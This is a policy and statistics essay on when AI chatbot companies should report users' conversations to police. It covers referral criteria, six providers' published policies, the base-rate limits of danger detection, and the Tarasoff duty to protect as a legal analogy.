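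Because each step looks small, someone might accept a scanner, then a person to check its results, then a call to the police if that person is worried, and so end up accepting a felony charge for a diary entry. The study guards against this by comparing each stage with the original conversation rather than with the previous stage.

This makes the starting point very important, and nobody has settled what it should be. Cheon and colleagues stipulate that a company may use a conversation only to reply to the user and must justify any other use. They do accept scanning and review to prevent abuse, if the company discloses the scope of both. They acknowledge that this starting point is a value judgement, not a norm they observed among users. They borrow their exceptions from counselling and private messages, where serious danger can override the rule of confidentiality. They give less weight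 to the rules for social media, because people write posts for others to read. A reader who thinks that typing to a commercial chatbot is closer to posting on a monitored message board could use the same method and reach much looser criteria.

### The eight criteria

A referral that fails a *required* criterion cannot be justified. One that fails a *presumptive* criterion can be justified only under a narrow exception that the company published beforehand. A *recommended* criterion gives users more protection, but a referral can be justified without meeting it. Cheon and colleagues wrote the criteria to judge policies and did not grade individual referrals. The last column shows how the criteria might apply to the Florida case as the press reported it.

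| Criterion | What it demands | Strength | The Florida referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Met |
| 2. Imminence | The harm is about to happen | Presumptive | Met by her first message, less clearly by the second |
| 3. Identifiable target | A person, place or group at risk | Presumptive | Met |
| 4. Judgement | Facts in the conversation, human review, and advance publication of the facts that decide a referral | Required | First two apparently met, third not |
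| 5. Recipient | Only risks to others go to the police | Recommended | Met |
| 6. Minimisation | The company discloses what kinds of information it sends, and sends only what is necessary | Required | Unclear |
| 7. Control over later use | The state separately controls use of the chat itself as grounds for punishment | Recommended, for the state | No sign of it |
| 8. Notice | Criteria and procedures in advance; word to the user once the risk has passed | Required in advance, recommended afterwards | Anthropic had published only the situations in which it may share data |

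The strengths come mostly from three sets of American rules on averting harm: HIPAA's health-privacy rules, the emergency exception for providers, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three require serious harm and a judgement based on facts or good faith, so the study treats these as required. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim, so a target is presumptive. All three also include imminence in some form, but the study still makes it presumptive. A strict requirement would miss a user who has bought a weapon and scouted a location but named no date.

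Cheon and colleagues allow an exception for such users if the chat shows their weapons or other means and their preparations in concrete detail, and if a human reviewer has confirmed that they intend to attack and realistically could. This seems better than asking only whether a danger is credible, because a reviewer can point to a purchase or a visit in the text. This test might still have missed Van Rootselaar. If she had told ChatGPT about her 3D-printed ammunition device before June 2025, that could count as preparation, but several days of gun-violence scenarios would not.

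However, a threat with concrete details can still be a joke. The San Francisco man named a target and a rifle, the Korean man named a target and a delivery method, and both said later that they were joking. On their words alone, both messages meet the criteria for severity and target. The criteria are good at separating precise threats from vague ones, but the writing that OpenAI saw before the killings in Tumbler Ridge reportedly consisted of scenarios.

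Taken literally, the required conditions also mean that none of the companies Cheon and colleagues examined can make a justified referral, even one that stops a massacre. The fourth criterion requires a company to publish the facts that decide a referral, and none of them does. Few people would accept this result. It makes more sense to treat poor disclosure as a fault that the company should correct in its general practice, and still expect it to call the police when a reviewer finds a real emergency.

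Sharing less of a user's conversation with police can make mistakes more likely. When Anthropic withheld the San Francisco messages, it protected the man's privacy but kept the police from seeing for themselves whether he sounded serious. Cheon and colleagues propose that companies send relevant excerpts and necessary identifying details, and that police go through legal process to get anything more. But a company that has raised an alarm will tend to pick alarming excerpts. Including the surrounding messages and the chatbot's replies would expose more of the user's life but give the police a better chance of recognising a joke.

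### What six companies publish

Cheon and colleagues then checked how much of this the companies tell their users. They collected policies in October 2026 and analysed 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Three of the researchers each made 48 judgements, eight per company. All three agreed on 40 at first, and on 41 (85%) after they settled which kind of document should take precedence and reconsidered seven judgements. A majority decided the rest.

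That figure measures how consistently three people applied the same guidelines, not whether the guidelines are right. Some of the agreement was easy to reach. For instance, all three could see that no company promises to tell users after a referral. They disagreed only about severity, advance notice and minimisation.

OpenAI did best, because it was the only company that limited police reports to imminent risks of harm to others and the only one that said people decide whether to refer a case. Only Microsoft committed to limiting how much information it passes on. Anthropic reserves the right to report at its sole discretion and may send both the user's inputs and Claude's outputs. Google and xAI publish only general provisions on sharing data, which do not mention the police.

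None of the six requires an identifiable target. Five have a principle of notifying users when a government asks for their information, but none extends it to referrals, which the company starts itself. A user is therefore more likely to hear about a police request than about a referral.

OpenAI's good result depends on which of its documents takes precedence. Its safety notice of April 2026 limits referrals to imminent and credible risks to others, but its privacy policy, updated later, still allows it to share data with governments to protect rights and property. OpenAI does not say which takes precedence. Cheon and colleagues gave precedence to whichever document deals specifically with referrals. If the general policy took precedence instead, OpenAI would not count as having narrowed its referrals, Microsoft would not count as having limited what it sends, and no company would meet either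 condition. The three researchers initially interpreted the documents this way.

Anthropic's documents are just as hard to interpret together. Dellinger thought the Florida report fell under the company's exception for emergencies that may bring imminent harm or death. Cheon and colleagues did not count that exception, because it is part of a policy on responding to government requests and a referral is not a response to one. An ordinary user is unlikely to work out which rule covers a referral when a journalist and a team of researchers disagree about it.

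Companies' practice may be better than their written policies. Anthropic's documents do not promise that a person will review a case before the company refers it, yet a person reviewed this one. If companies really follow the narrow rules, they could easily add a sentence saying so to their privacy policies. Their reluctance may come from wanting room to act on a danger they did not foresee, or from fear of liability if they miss one, but it leaves users unable to know what rules apply to what they confide.

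### Prevention and punishment

The seventh criterion, which concerns the state, matters most to the woman in Florida. Cheon and colleagues propose that a court should review a referred chat before prosecutors use it to punish the user for the conversation itself. They model this on American rules for addiction treatment, under which prosecutors may not use a patient's records against her without her consent or a court order. The court could consider whether the referral met the first four criteria and whether the user had done anything beyond writing.

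Prosecutors could still use chats as evidence of other crimes. The Chinese newspaper 环球时报, in *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), cites a Washington Post count of at least 12 American criminal and civil cases in two years that used chatbot logs as evidence. It also describes a Korean murder investigation in which a suspect's questions to ChatGPT about mixing drugs with alcohol helped police establish intent.

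In another Florida case, OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had described plans to kill his former girlfriend, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Deputies also had evidence from outside the chats. He had allegedly sent her explicit texts from disposable numbers after she blocked him, and once sent the name of her gym while she was inside, The Daily Wire reported. The charges included aggravated stalking as well as written threats. Court review of the chats would have done little to protect him, because the texts could support the stalking charge on their own.

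On the published facts, the Bonita Springs woman did nothing except write. Prosecutors might argue that a charge gives the authorities continuing control over someone who could be dangerous, whereas a visit ends when the officers leave. But Florida police have a gentler option: they can ask a court for a risk protection order, which takes guns away from a dangerous person without a conviction. The Korean officers did even less; they looked round the flat, talked to the man and left. The Florida messages might have been true, which is a strong reason to report them, but that doesn't justify sending her to prison if they were false.

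### Whether people confide less

Punishment also affects people who are never reported. Someone who reads about the arrest may decide to keep a violent thought to herself, just as some patients already hide suicidal thoughts from their doctors. The best evidence on whether people hold back in this way concerns government surveillance.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of American surveillance online. Cheon and colleagues cite research on what followed. Jonathon Penney found that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, and Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that searches fell for terms that users thought might attract the government's attention. In a later survey by Penney, most respondents said they would be more careful about their searches if they knew the government was monitoring them. The survey is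 the weakest of the three because respondents only predicted their own caution. The other two studies recorded what people did, although comparing behaviour before and after a news event can also pick up other changes.

These findings make it likely that some chatbot users will hold back, but they cannot show how many. The effect may be smaller than it was among Wikipedia readers, because avoiding an article means giving up very little, whereas someone in distress may have nobody else to write to and carry on regardless. It could also be larger, because a confession reveals more than a search, and people can more easily imagine being arrested at home than having their data collected in bulk. Research on chatbot users, which Cheon and colleagues also cite, has found that they already weigh privacy risks when deciding what to disclose. Whether they accept disclosure to third parties depends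 on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details, neither of which a police report meets.

The woman in Florida wrote her messages seven months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and weeks after the San Francisco story, so publicity did not stop her. Her case is weak evidence that publicity doesn't deter others, because people it stopped from writing such messages cannot appear in an arrest report.

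Cheon and colleagues expect that publishing specific criteria may reduce the chilling effect. This is plausible because users who know that only an imminent danger to others is reported to the police can safely confide everything else, instead of guessing what a vague rule covers. Nobody seems to have tested this on chatbot users, and Cheon and colleagues leave the effect of referral policies on help-seeking to future surveys.

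A provider could learn more than a survey would show by randomly assigning new users to three groups. One group would see a vague notice that the provider may share data for safety, another would see the exact threshold for sharing, and the third would get only the usual link to its policies. Software could then count how often each group mentions violent thoughts, without anyone reading the chats. The exact notice would give users only the information that Cheon and colleagues think companies already owe them, so the ethical concern would be about the group that got the usual link.

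## How often an alarm raised from a chat would be right

Anthropic's reviewers had to guess whether one woman in Florida meant what she wrote. A company with hundreds of millions of users makes such guesses all the time. The share it gets right depends on how good its software and staff are and on how rare real danger is. The *base rate* is the share of all users, or of all flagged users, who would cause or suffer the harm. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are correct.

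### How many users show signs of danger

The best public figure on suicide comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that the estimate might change significantly as its methods improved, but it does not seem to have published a newer one. In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the 2025 data to estimate the number at more than a million users a week.

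Far fewer users die by suicide than show signs of suicide risk. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts the suicide rate in the general population at 0.01% a year. If ChatGPT's users die at that rate, about 1,500 die by suicide each week, or one for every 800 who show signs. Attempts are harder to compare because the study's figure of 1.5% a year is for self-harm, which includes injuries by people who did not intend to die. Even at that rate, about 230,000 users would harm themselves each week, and about five times as many show signs.

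The gap exists because suicidal thinking can last for years, while an attempt is a single event. One person can appear in OpenAI's count every week. *Suicide risk assessment*, a review of why suicide is so hard to predict, describes a study in which more than 80,000 people reported whether they had recently thought of being dead or harming themselves, and were then followed for four years. Suicide killed 1 in 3,000 of those who had no such thoughts and 10 in 3,000 of those who had them almost every day. Even in the group with near-daily thoughts, 299 out of 300 people did not die by suicide during the study.

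Planned attacks are rarer still. OpenAI's 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 are about 15 a week, or one for every 78,000 users who show signs of suicidal planning. Referrals are a poor count of attackers because some are mistaken and OpenAI misses some attackers. But even if it missed 99 of every 100, users planning an attack would be hundreds of times rarer than users who show signs of planning suicide. Many people are angry enough to write about hurting someone, but very few go on to choose a target and get a weapon.

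### A worked example

Suppose 100 out of a million users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. All these figures are assumptions.

The detector raises 90 correct alarms. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless users, which is about 1,000 people. The positive predictive value is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real cases that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless users it flags, then

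positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

OpenAI makes the same point about its own measurements, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for the disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose human reviewers read all 1,090 conversations and keep 80% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 72 attackers and 50 harmless people, so about 59% of the referrals would be right. Together, the detector and reviewers miss 28 attackers, 10 because the detector never flagged them and 18 because a reviewer dismissed them.

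Review helps a great deal here, but the assumption is generous. Reviewers read the same text as the detector, and a convincing short story may fool both. They also need time. At this rate of flagging, 800 million users would produce about 870,000 flags. If that many arrived every week and each took ten minutes to read, the company would need about 3,600 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

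The result also depends heavily on the first assumption. If there were 10 attackers in a million users instead of 100, then after review only about 13% of the referrals would be right. With one attacker, a little over 1% would be.

OpenAI's real process must be much stricter than the one in the example, which would produce nearly 100,000 referrals for 800 million users. OpenAI made about 200 in a quarter. That strictness could make its referrals quite accurate, but it probably also means that OpenAI misses many real attackers, and no outsider can tell how many.

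### What researchers have measured

Studies of suicide prediction have found much lower accuracy than the example assumes. Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of machine-learning algorithms, covering 35 million records. Many of the algorithms looked for patterns in health records. Depending on the outcome and the type of study, the algorithms identified 45% to 82% of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital after harming themselves. They wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of everyone else, at least 50 times the rate in the example. Only 6% to 17% of their alarms were right. The researchers judged the algorithms too inaccurate for screening people or deciding who should get treatment first, and no better than the older questionnaires.

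The *likelihood ratio* measures how much an alarm should change anyone's mind. It is how many times more often the alarm goes off for people who will come to harm than for people who won't. It is 900 in the example and was between 6.5 and 9.9 in the pooled studies. The table shows what an algorithm with a ratio of 10 would achieve in different groups over a year. Spittal and colleagues report the values of 0.1%, 17% and 66%, and the other three follow from the same formula.

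| Group and outcome | Base rate | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Former psychiatric inpatients, suicide | 0.5% | 5% |
| General population, self-harm | 1.5% | 13% |
| People treated in hospital for self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% |
| Former psychiatric inpatients, self-harm | 6.5% | 41% |
| People treated in hospital for self-harm, self-harm again | 16% | 66% |

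The algorithm is equally good in every row. A hospital that used it on patients who had already harmed themselves would be right in two of every three alarms, while a chatbot company that used it to predict suicide among all its users would be right in one of every 1,000.

For the same reason, a high accuracy figure in a published test can mean very little. In one of the 53 studies, by Edgcomb, 90% of the alarms were right, and in another, by Coley, 4% were. Both algorithms correctly cleared about 92% of the people who did not harm themselves. The results differ mostly because 47% of the 600 children in Edgcomb's sample had harmed themselves, compared with 0.7% of Coley's 530,639 outpatients. At Coley's rate of self-harm, about 7% of the alarms from Edgcomb's algorithm would have been right.

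Older reviews are no more encouraging. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, cite a review of 35 studies of suicide prediction, all of which either had a high risk of bias or fell short of its accuracy targets. One undemanding target was to correctly classify as safe at least half of the people who were safe. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* quotes another review, which found that 17 models were accurate overall but that their accuracy in predicting a future suicide was "near zero". Suicide is rare, so a model that classified everyone as safe would be right about nearly everyone without predicting any suicides.

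There is less evidence on violence. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation*, a study of offenders with psychosis, cites in passing a finding that 50 years of research had not improved the prediction of rare events such as suicide, serious violence and homicide. The study did not measure this itself, but the finding gives no reason to expect attackers to be easier to predict.

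A chat could still be better evidence than a health record, because it may contain the plan itself, with a day and a place. An algorithm using a health record has to forecast the next few months or years from diagnoses and past admissions. A provider could therefore do better than the pooled results, though nobody has published evidence that one does.

### How well language models read a conversation

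Recent tests of language models mostly measure whether a program gives a text the same label as the researchers did, which is easier than prediction. A program could detect every suicidal statement on ChatGPT and still be unable to predict which few of those 1.2 million people would die.

Even this is difficult for programs when the signs are faint. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) compared how well language models and moderation services, ready-made filters that companies use to screen content, sorted texts into four levels of suicide risk. The study used the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases caught, and is 1 for a perfect program. For low-risk mentions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79. For suicidal ideation, or thoughts of suicide without action, no program scored above 0.32. The moderation services were best at recognising suicide attempts, with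 scores just over 0.7, but only because they also put many milder texts in that category. A provider that escalated cases based on their output would raise many needless alarms.

Only 54 of the texts showed ideation, and the scores may be out of date because developers have since released stronger models. But the difficulty is partly in the language, since passive thoughts of death can sound like ordinary sadness. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) also found milder ideation harder to recognise than high risk, in call transcripts. In a pilot study that Hanson cites in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, without saying how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. Several American states now require chatbot companies to use "evidence-based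 methods" to detect suicidal intent, but Hanson knows of no scalable and validated way to predict it outside clinical settings.

*SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested models on Chinese group chats, revealing each conversation a little at a time. The models could dismiss harmless uses of alarming words after seeing only 30% of the conversation, but evidence of high risk often came late, was only implied, or was scattered over several messages. A detector that checks each message separately would therefore tend to miss the most dangerous cases.

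OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes in which a model records worrying things a user wrote earlier. ChatGPT can consult them in later chats for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of risk that emerged across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These figures measure how ChatGPT replied, not how many users it correctly identified as dangerous. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A mistaken note does little damage if it only makes ChatGPT gentler, but it could do much more if a reviewer relied on it when deciding whether to call the police.

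High scores in these tests need the same correction for the base rate. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) built detectors for eight risk factors in chatbot conversations, mostly things the chatbot does, such as claiming to have emotions. The best system's flags were right 86% of the time, and it caught 76% of the cases. If half of the test conversations contained the factor, the system wrongly flagged about 12% of the others. If a detector with those error rates looked for a sign as rare as suicidal planning is on ChatGPT, less than 1% of its flags would be right. The even split is an assumption, but any test set in which real cases are more common than in actual use will make a detector's flags look more accurate than they would be in use.

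### What a reviewer can and cannot check

A reviewer can compare a message with the rest of the conversation. A threat is probably fiction if the user asked for a thriller plot an hour earlier and has been correcting the dialogue since, but probably not if the user has asked about the same woman's timetable on nine evenings. The reviewer can also look up whether a named school exists and whether the account has a history of similar messages.

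Someone who is planning an attack can claim to be writing a novel, and someone who is joking may never say so. Tone is easy to misread in writing, especially across languages and age groups. Trained people disagree even about questions that seem easier than judging how dangerous a stranger is. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

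The provider does not know for certain who is typing, since a teenager may be using his father's account. An internet address can give a rough location, as it did for the police in Korea, but it may not identify the right flat, and a user can disguise it. Someone could also type a false confession into a former partner's account to send armed officers to the partner's home, as hoax callers already do by telephone. A login from an unfamiliar device might reveal the hoax, but not if the culprit used the victim's own laptop.

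A reviewer cannot see whether a user owns a gun. OpenAI reported a Florida man for describing plans to kill his former girlfriend. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*), but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns. He pleaded guilty, and the court gave him eight years' probation.

That alarm is hard to judge, because although he had committed a crime, nobody will ever know whether he would have killed her. When the police step in early and nothing happens, a prevented murder looks the same as a false alarm. Even if OpenAI publishes how many of its referrals led to charges or convictions, those numbers will not measure the share of referrals that concerned a real danger.

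The only checking the model can do itself is to ask follow-up questions, such as whether a passage is for a story, whether the user has the pills in the house, or whether anyone else knows. *Development and validation of the SuPr-10 questionnaire for suicidality assessment* gives a rough idea of how much a doctor can learn from a patient's answers. Of 511 patients with symptoms of depression, 21.5% had attempted suicide at some time. The share was 34% among those with at least one point on the questionnaire's risk scale and 50% among those with seven or more. The stricter cut-off identified only 39% of the people with a past attempt, compared with 83% for the looser one.

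A high score on this questionnaire multiplies the odds by a little under four. If questions about violence worked as well, they would raise a one-in-10,000 chance to about one in 2,700, which is still too low to justify calling anyone. They would raise the 8% chance after the detector's flag to 25%. Questions are therefore most useful once something else has already made the danger likely. The comparison is loose, because the questionnaire identified past attempts, not future ones, and patients have little reason to deceive a doctor about them. A user planning an attack has a strong reason to lie, and could learn from the questions which details to leave out.

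The answers can be useful for more than estimating a probability. If a suicidal user says that her brother is in the next room, the assistant can encourage her to go and talk to him.

### When a report is worth making

How likely a danger must be before a report is justified depends on what is at stake. The formula for Marta's case weighed the loss *L* against the cost *E* of a false alarm, but it assumed that intervening always worked. A fuller rule adds *a*, the chance that a report averts the harm, and *D*, the loss because other people stop confiding. If *p* is the probability that the harm will happen unless the provider acts, the provider should escalate when

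*paL* > (1 − *p*)*E* + *D*.

The factor *a* allows for a report that the police never read or cannot use.

Suppose that *a* is 13%, the invented figure for the chance that a report would have stopped the Tumbler Ridge attack, and leave *D* aside for now. If the provider reported everyone the detector flagged, 8% of alarms would be correct, and the harm would have to be about 85 times as bad as a false alarm to justify a report. If it reported only after human review, 59% would be correct, and the harm would have to be about five times as bad.

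Most people would accept 85 embarrassing visits from the police to prevent one murder. But a false alarm can also lead to a felony charge or weeks in custody, and police visits to people in crisis sometimes end in injury or death. A provider that wants to report people on weak evidence needs to know how its referrals turn out, because it cannot estimate *E* otherwise.

The same formula justifies encouragement at a much lower probability. An unneeded helpline number has so little downside that an assistant can reasonably offer one when the chance of harm is a fraction of a percent. The user may need it even if she would never attempt suicide, since anyone who thinks about death every day is suffering. Spittal and colleagues recommend something similar for hospitals, which would stop sorting self-harm patients by predicted risk and give all of them a needs assessment, treatment for treatable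 causes, and proper aftercare.

### When a policy drives away too many people

The loss from deterred disclosure, *D*, depends on what users believe about a company's practice and hardly at all on any single report, so it makes more sense to calculate *D* for a whole policy than for each report.

Suppose 100 users would confide a serious danger to an assistant that only encourages them to seek help, and this encouragement gets 20 of them to someone who can help. Suppose also that if the provider escalated every case, 40% of those who confided would get help, but some of the 100 would no longer confide and would get none. If 30 stay silent, escalation helps 28 of the remaining 70, which is still more than encouragement does. If 50 stay silent, it helps 20, the same as encouragement. If more than 50 stay silent, it helps fewer.

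The break-even share of deterred users is 1 − *e*/*r*, where *e* is the success rate of encouragement and *r* is that of escalation. If escalation helped 25% instead of 40%, it would help fewer people than encouragement once more than a fifth of users stopped confiding. If escalation still helped 40%, but those who stopped confiding had a 10% chance of finding help elsewhere, the break-even share would rise from half to two-thirds.

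No provider escalates every case. Suppose one escalates only 1% of the people who confide in it and encourages the rest. The policy helps 20.2% of them instead of 20%, and that gain disappears if even 1% of all confiders are frightened off. A narrow reporting rule can therefore do more harm than good if users believe it is broad, which is a practical reason to publish the threshold. The policy can tolerate a larger loss of users if the provider picks its cases well. If each person in that 1% faced or posed 100 times as much danger as each of the others, the policy would remain worthwhile until about a third of users stopped confiding.

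Nobody has measured any of these rates for chatbot users, and the model omits several factors that could change its result. It treats people who stop confiding as being at average risk, but they might be the people in most danger, such as a woman whose husband will hurt her if the police come. They might also be people who were never going to act. The model omits the harm that escalation can do to someone in real danger. It counts only people who confide, but when a user plans violence, the person who needs protection is someone else, who benefits from the user's trust only if it leads to a warning or a change of mind. It also covers only one conversation, although an assistant can try again with a user who trusts it enough to return.

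## Tarasoff: when therapists must break confidence to protect others

American psychotherapists have worked for fifty years under a rule that might stop patients from confiding in them. In many states they have a *duty to protect*, meaning the law requires them to take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient threatens. The duty arose from a 1969 murder in California, and some lawyers now want courts to extend it to AI companies.

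### What the police knew and Tatiana Tarasoff did not

Prosenjit Poddar was a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, and an outpatient of Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital. He was obsessed with Tatiana Tarasoff, another student, who had turned him down. In August 1969, he told Moore he was going to kill a woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out who she was.

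Moore consulted two colleagues, who agreed that a mental hospital should hold Poddar for observation. He told the campus police this in person and then by letter. Officers picked Poddar up, found him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, told staff to destroy Moore's notes, and stopped the attempt to have Poddar committed. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share a flat near her home, and on 27 October, soon after her return, Poddar killed her.

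Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, would leave such judgements to the police, but the officers in this case met Poddar face to face and misjudged him. Poddar never went back to therapy after they released him, so Moore lost contact with him about two months before the killing.

### The ruling and the dissent

Tarasoff's parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California allowed the claim against the therapists and their employer to go ahead. The judges assumed the parents' account was true and asked whether it would justify a lawsuit, so they never decided whether Moore had been negligent.

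American law does not usually require people to control someone else's behaviour or to warn those at risk from it. Courts make an exception for anyone who has a *special relationship* with the dangerous person or the victim. They had already held doctors liable to people who caught a disease from a patient after the doctor failed to diagnose it or to warn the family. The majority in *Tarasoff* extended this liability to therapists. A therapist who decides that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or who should have decided so by the standards of the profession, must use reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else.

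The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that therapists need only use ordinary professional skill, and that these therapists had predicted the killing. It considered some needless warnings acceptable because others might save lives. It also said therapists should not routinely report threats, since patients make many and carry out few. They should break confidence only when necessary to avert danger, and then discreetly.

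The court ruled that the police were not liable. Officers had known of the threat and had held Poddar in custody, but they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff.

Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had actually foreseen the murder. He wrote that holding therapists liable for predictions they *should* have made would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". Justice Clark dissented, arguing that people who needed treatment would avoid it, that those who came would withhold information, and that a therapist who reported a patient would destroy the trust that makes treatment work. He also argued that therapists afraid of being sued would issue warnings or commit patients whenever they were in doubt. He predicted that the ruling would increase violence overall.

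### What the states require

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that only permit therapists to break confidence, and four that have neither rule. The permissive rules are similar to the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception for technology companies.

Under California's 1985 statute, the duty arises when a patient communicates a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist meets it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. The duty does not cover patients who threaten only themselves. It is narrower in Arizona, where it applies only when a patient explicitly threatens imminent serious harm or death to a clearly identifiable victim, apparently intends to carry out the threat, and is able to do so.

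If press accounts of Van Rootselaar's conversations are complete, she named no victim, so a therapist in California who heard the same things might have had no duty to report her.

Therapists have rarely lost these cases. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* found 70 relevant appellate cases between 1985 and 2006, six of them verdicts for the plaintiff. Laws that require a warning seemed to protect clinicians best, probably because they spell out what a therapist has to do, whereas laws that only permit a warning leave a jury to decide whether silence was reasonable.

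### How therapists and patients reacted

Fear of liability changed what therapists did even though few of them lost in court. *Warning Third Parties* (Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports a 1987 postal survey of 872 psychotherapists. About 46% said they avoided potentially dangerous patients, and 40% of those, a little under a fifth of the whole sample, gave fear of *Tarasoff* liability as at least part of the reason. Others avoided such patients because the work was difficult or they feared for their own safety.

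The survey also gives some support to Clark's fear that patients would hold back. Six in ten therapists thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to reveal things once they knew the therapist might pass them on. But this is what therapists believed, and they had reason to think badly of a rule that exposed them to lawsuits.

Many patients probably did not know about the rule. Only 22% of the therapists always told patients that they might have to break confidence, and about half raised it when a patient had already threatened violence. Therapists who waited for a threat were more likely to feel that they had lost a patient over it than those who raised it routinely. Patients who make threats may be more likely to leave anyway, but the finding fits the idea that people accept a limit on confidentiality more easily if they hear of it first. In a 1986 survey by Miller and Thelen,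 which the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes, 69% of the public wrongly believed that everything a patient tells a psychologist stays confidential. So ten years after the ruling, most people could not have been avoiding therapy because of it.

Even before the 1976 ruling, half of the therapists who treated dangerous patients had warned a potential victim, the victim's family or the police at least once, according to an earlier survey that Rosenhan and colleagues cite. In 1987, 28% of therapists surveyed said they would warn a potential victim even without a legal duty, and another 69% said it would depend on the circumstances.

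### Did the duty lead to more killings?

The economist Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction about violence. States introduced their rules at different times, so Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, could compare each state's homicide rate before and after a change with the trend in other states. The data run from 1981 to 2003. In simplified form, the model is

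ln(*h*) = *αm* + *βd* + controls + state effect + year effect + error,

where *h* is the number of homicides per 100,000 people, *m* is 1 in years when a state has a mandatory duty and 0 otherwise, and *d* does the same for a permission. The state effect absorbs lasting differences between states, and the year effect absorbs national changes. The controls include unemployment, police spending, drug use and the number of psychologists. Edwards also allowed each state its own trend over time.

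An earlier version of the study estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. The published version, *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014), puts the increase at 0.4 homicides per 100,000 people, or 40 a year in a state of ten million. Permissive laws had no clear effect.

Two checks support the result. When Edwards left out killings by strangers, the estimated effect grew by about seven percentage points, as expected if the effect comes from patients who threaten people they know. The laws also showed no consistent link with car theft, larceny or robbery, so the result probably doesn't just reflect a general rise in crime.

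There are still good reasons for doubt. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If that were true of America and the whole effect came from this group, killings by this group would have had to rise by half. Edwards replies that the affected group is larger, because it includes people the laws kept out of treatment. But the surveys suggest that few patients knew the law and that many therapists would have warned people anyway, which makes such a large effect hard to believe.

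Many states adopted the duty between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was driving up murders in some cities but not others. No good measure of crack use exists for the whole period, so Edwards used drug deaths for the earlier years and federal cocaine arrests for the later ones. The comparison leaves out California, where the duty began in 1976, because the data start in 1981. Economists have since learned that this method can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes as it ages, because it compares states that adopt the law later with states that already have it. The estimate has also changed since an early draft, which is the source of the figure in the title of Behar's (2010) blog post, *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*.

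The study did not follow any patients, so it cannot show whether patients stopped talking or therapists stopped treating them. There seems to be no published replication or rebuttal. Relying on the 5% figure would be unwise, but there is even less evidence for the opposite belief, that a mandatory duty saves lives.

If the harm came mainly from therapists who turned patients away, an AI company that feared lawsuits could cause similar harm by closing the account of anyone who mentioned violence.

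### Does the argument carry over to AI companies?

Lior argues that courts should consider a similar duty for AI companies. Put in the terms of the 1976 opinion, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The company has a special relationship with its user.
2. It can foresee that the user will seriously hurt someone.
3. It is able to do something about it.
4. So it must take reasonable care to protect the person at risk.

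*AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026) explains the duty without relying on a special relationship, arguing that someone who has special knowledge of a serious threat and is in a position to address it may have to act. Knowledge and the ability to act cannot be enough, because the campus police had both and owed Tarasoff no duty. The case for a duty therefore depends on whether an AI provider is more like Moore or more like the officers.

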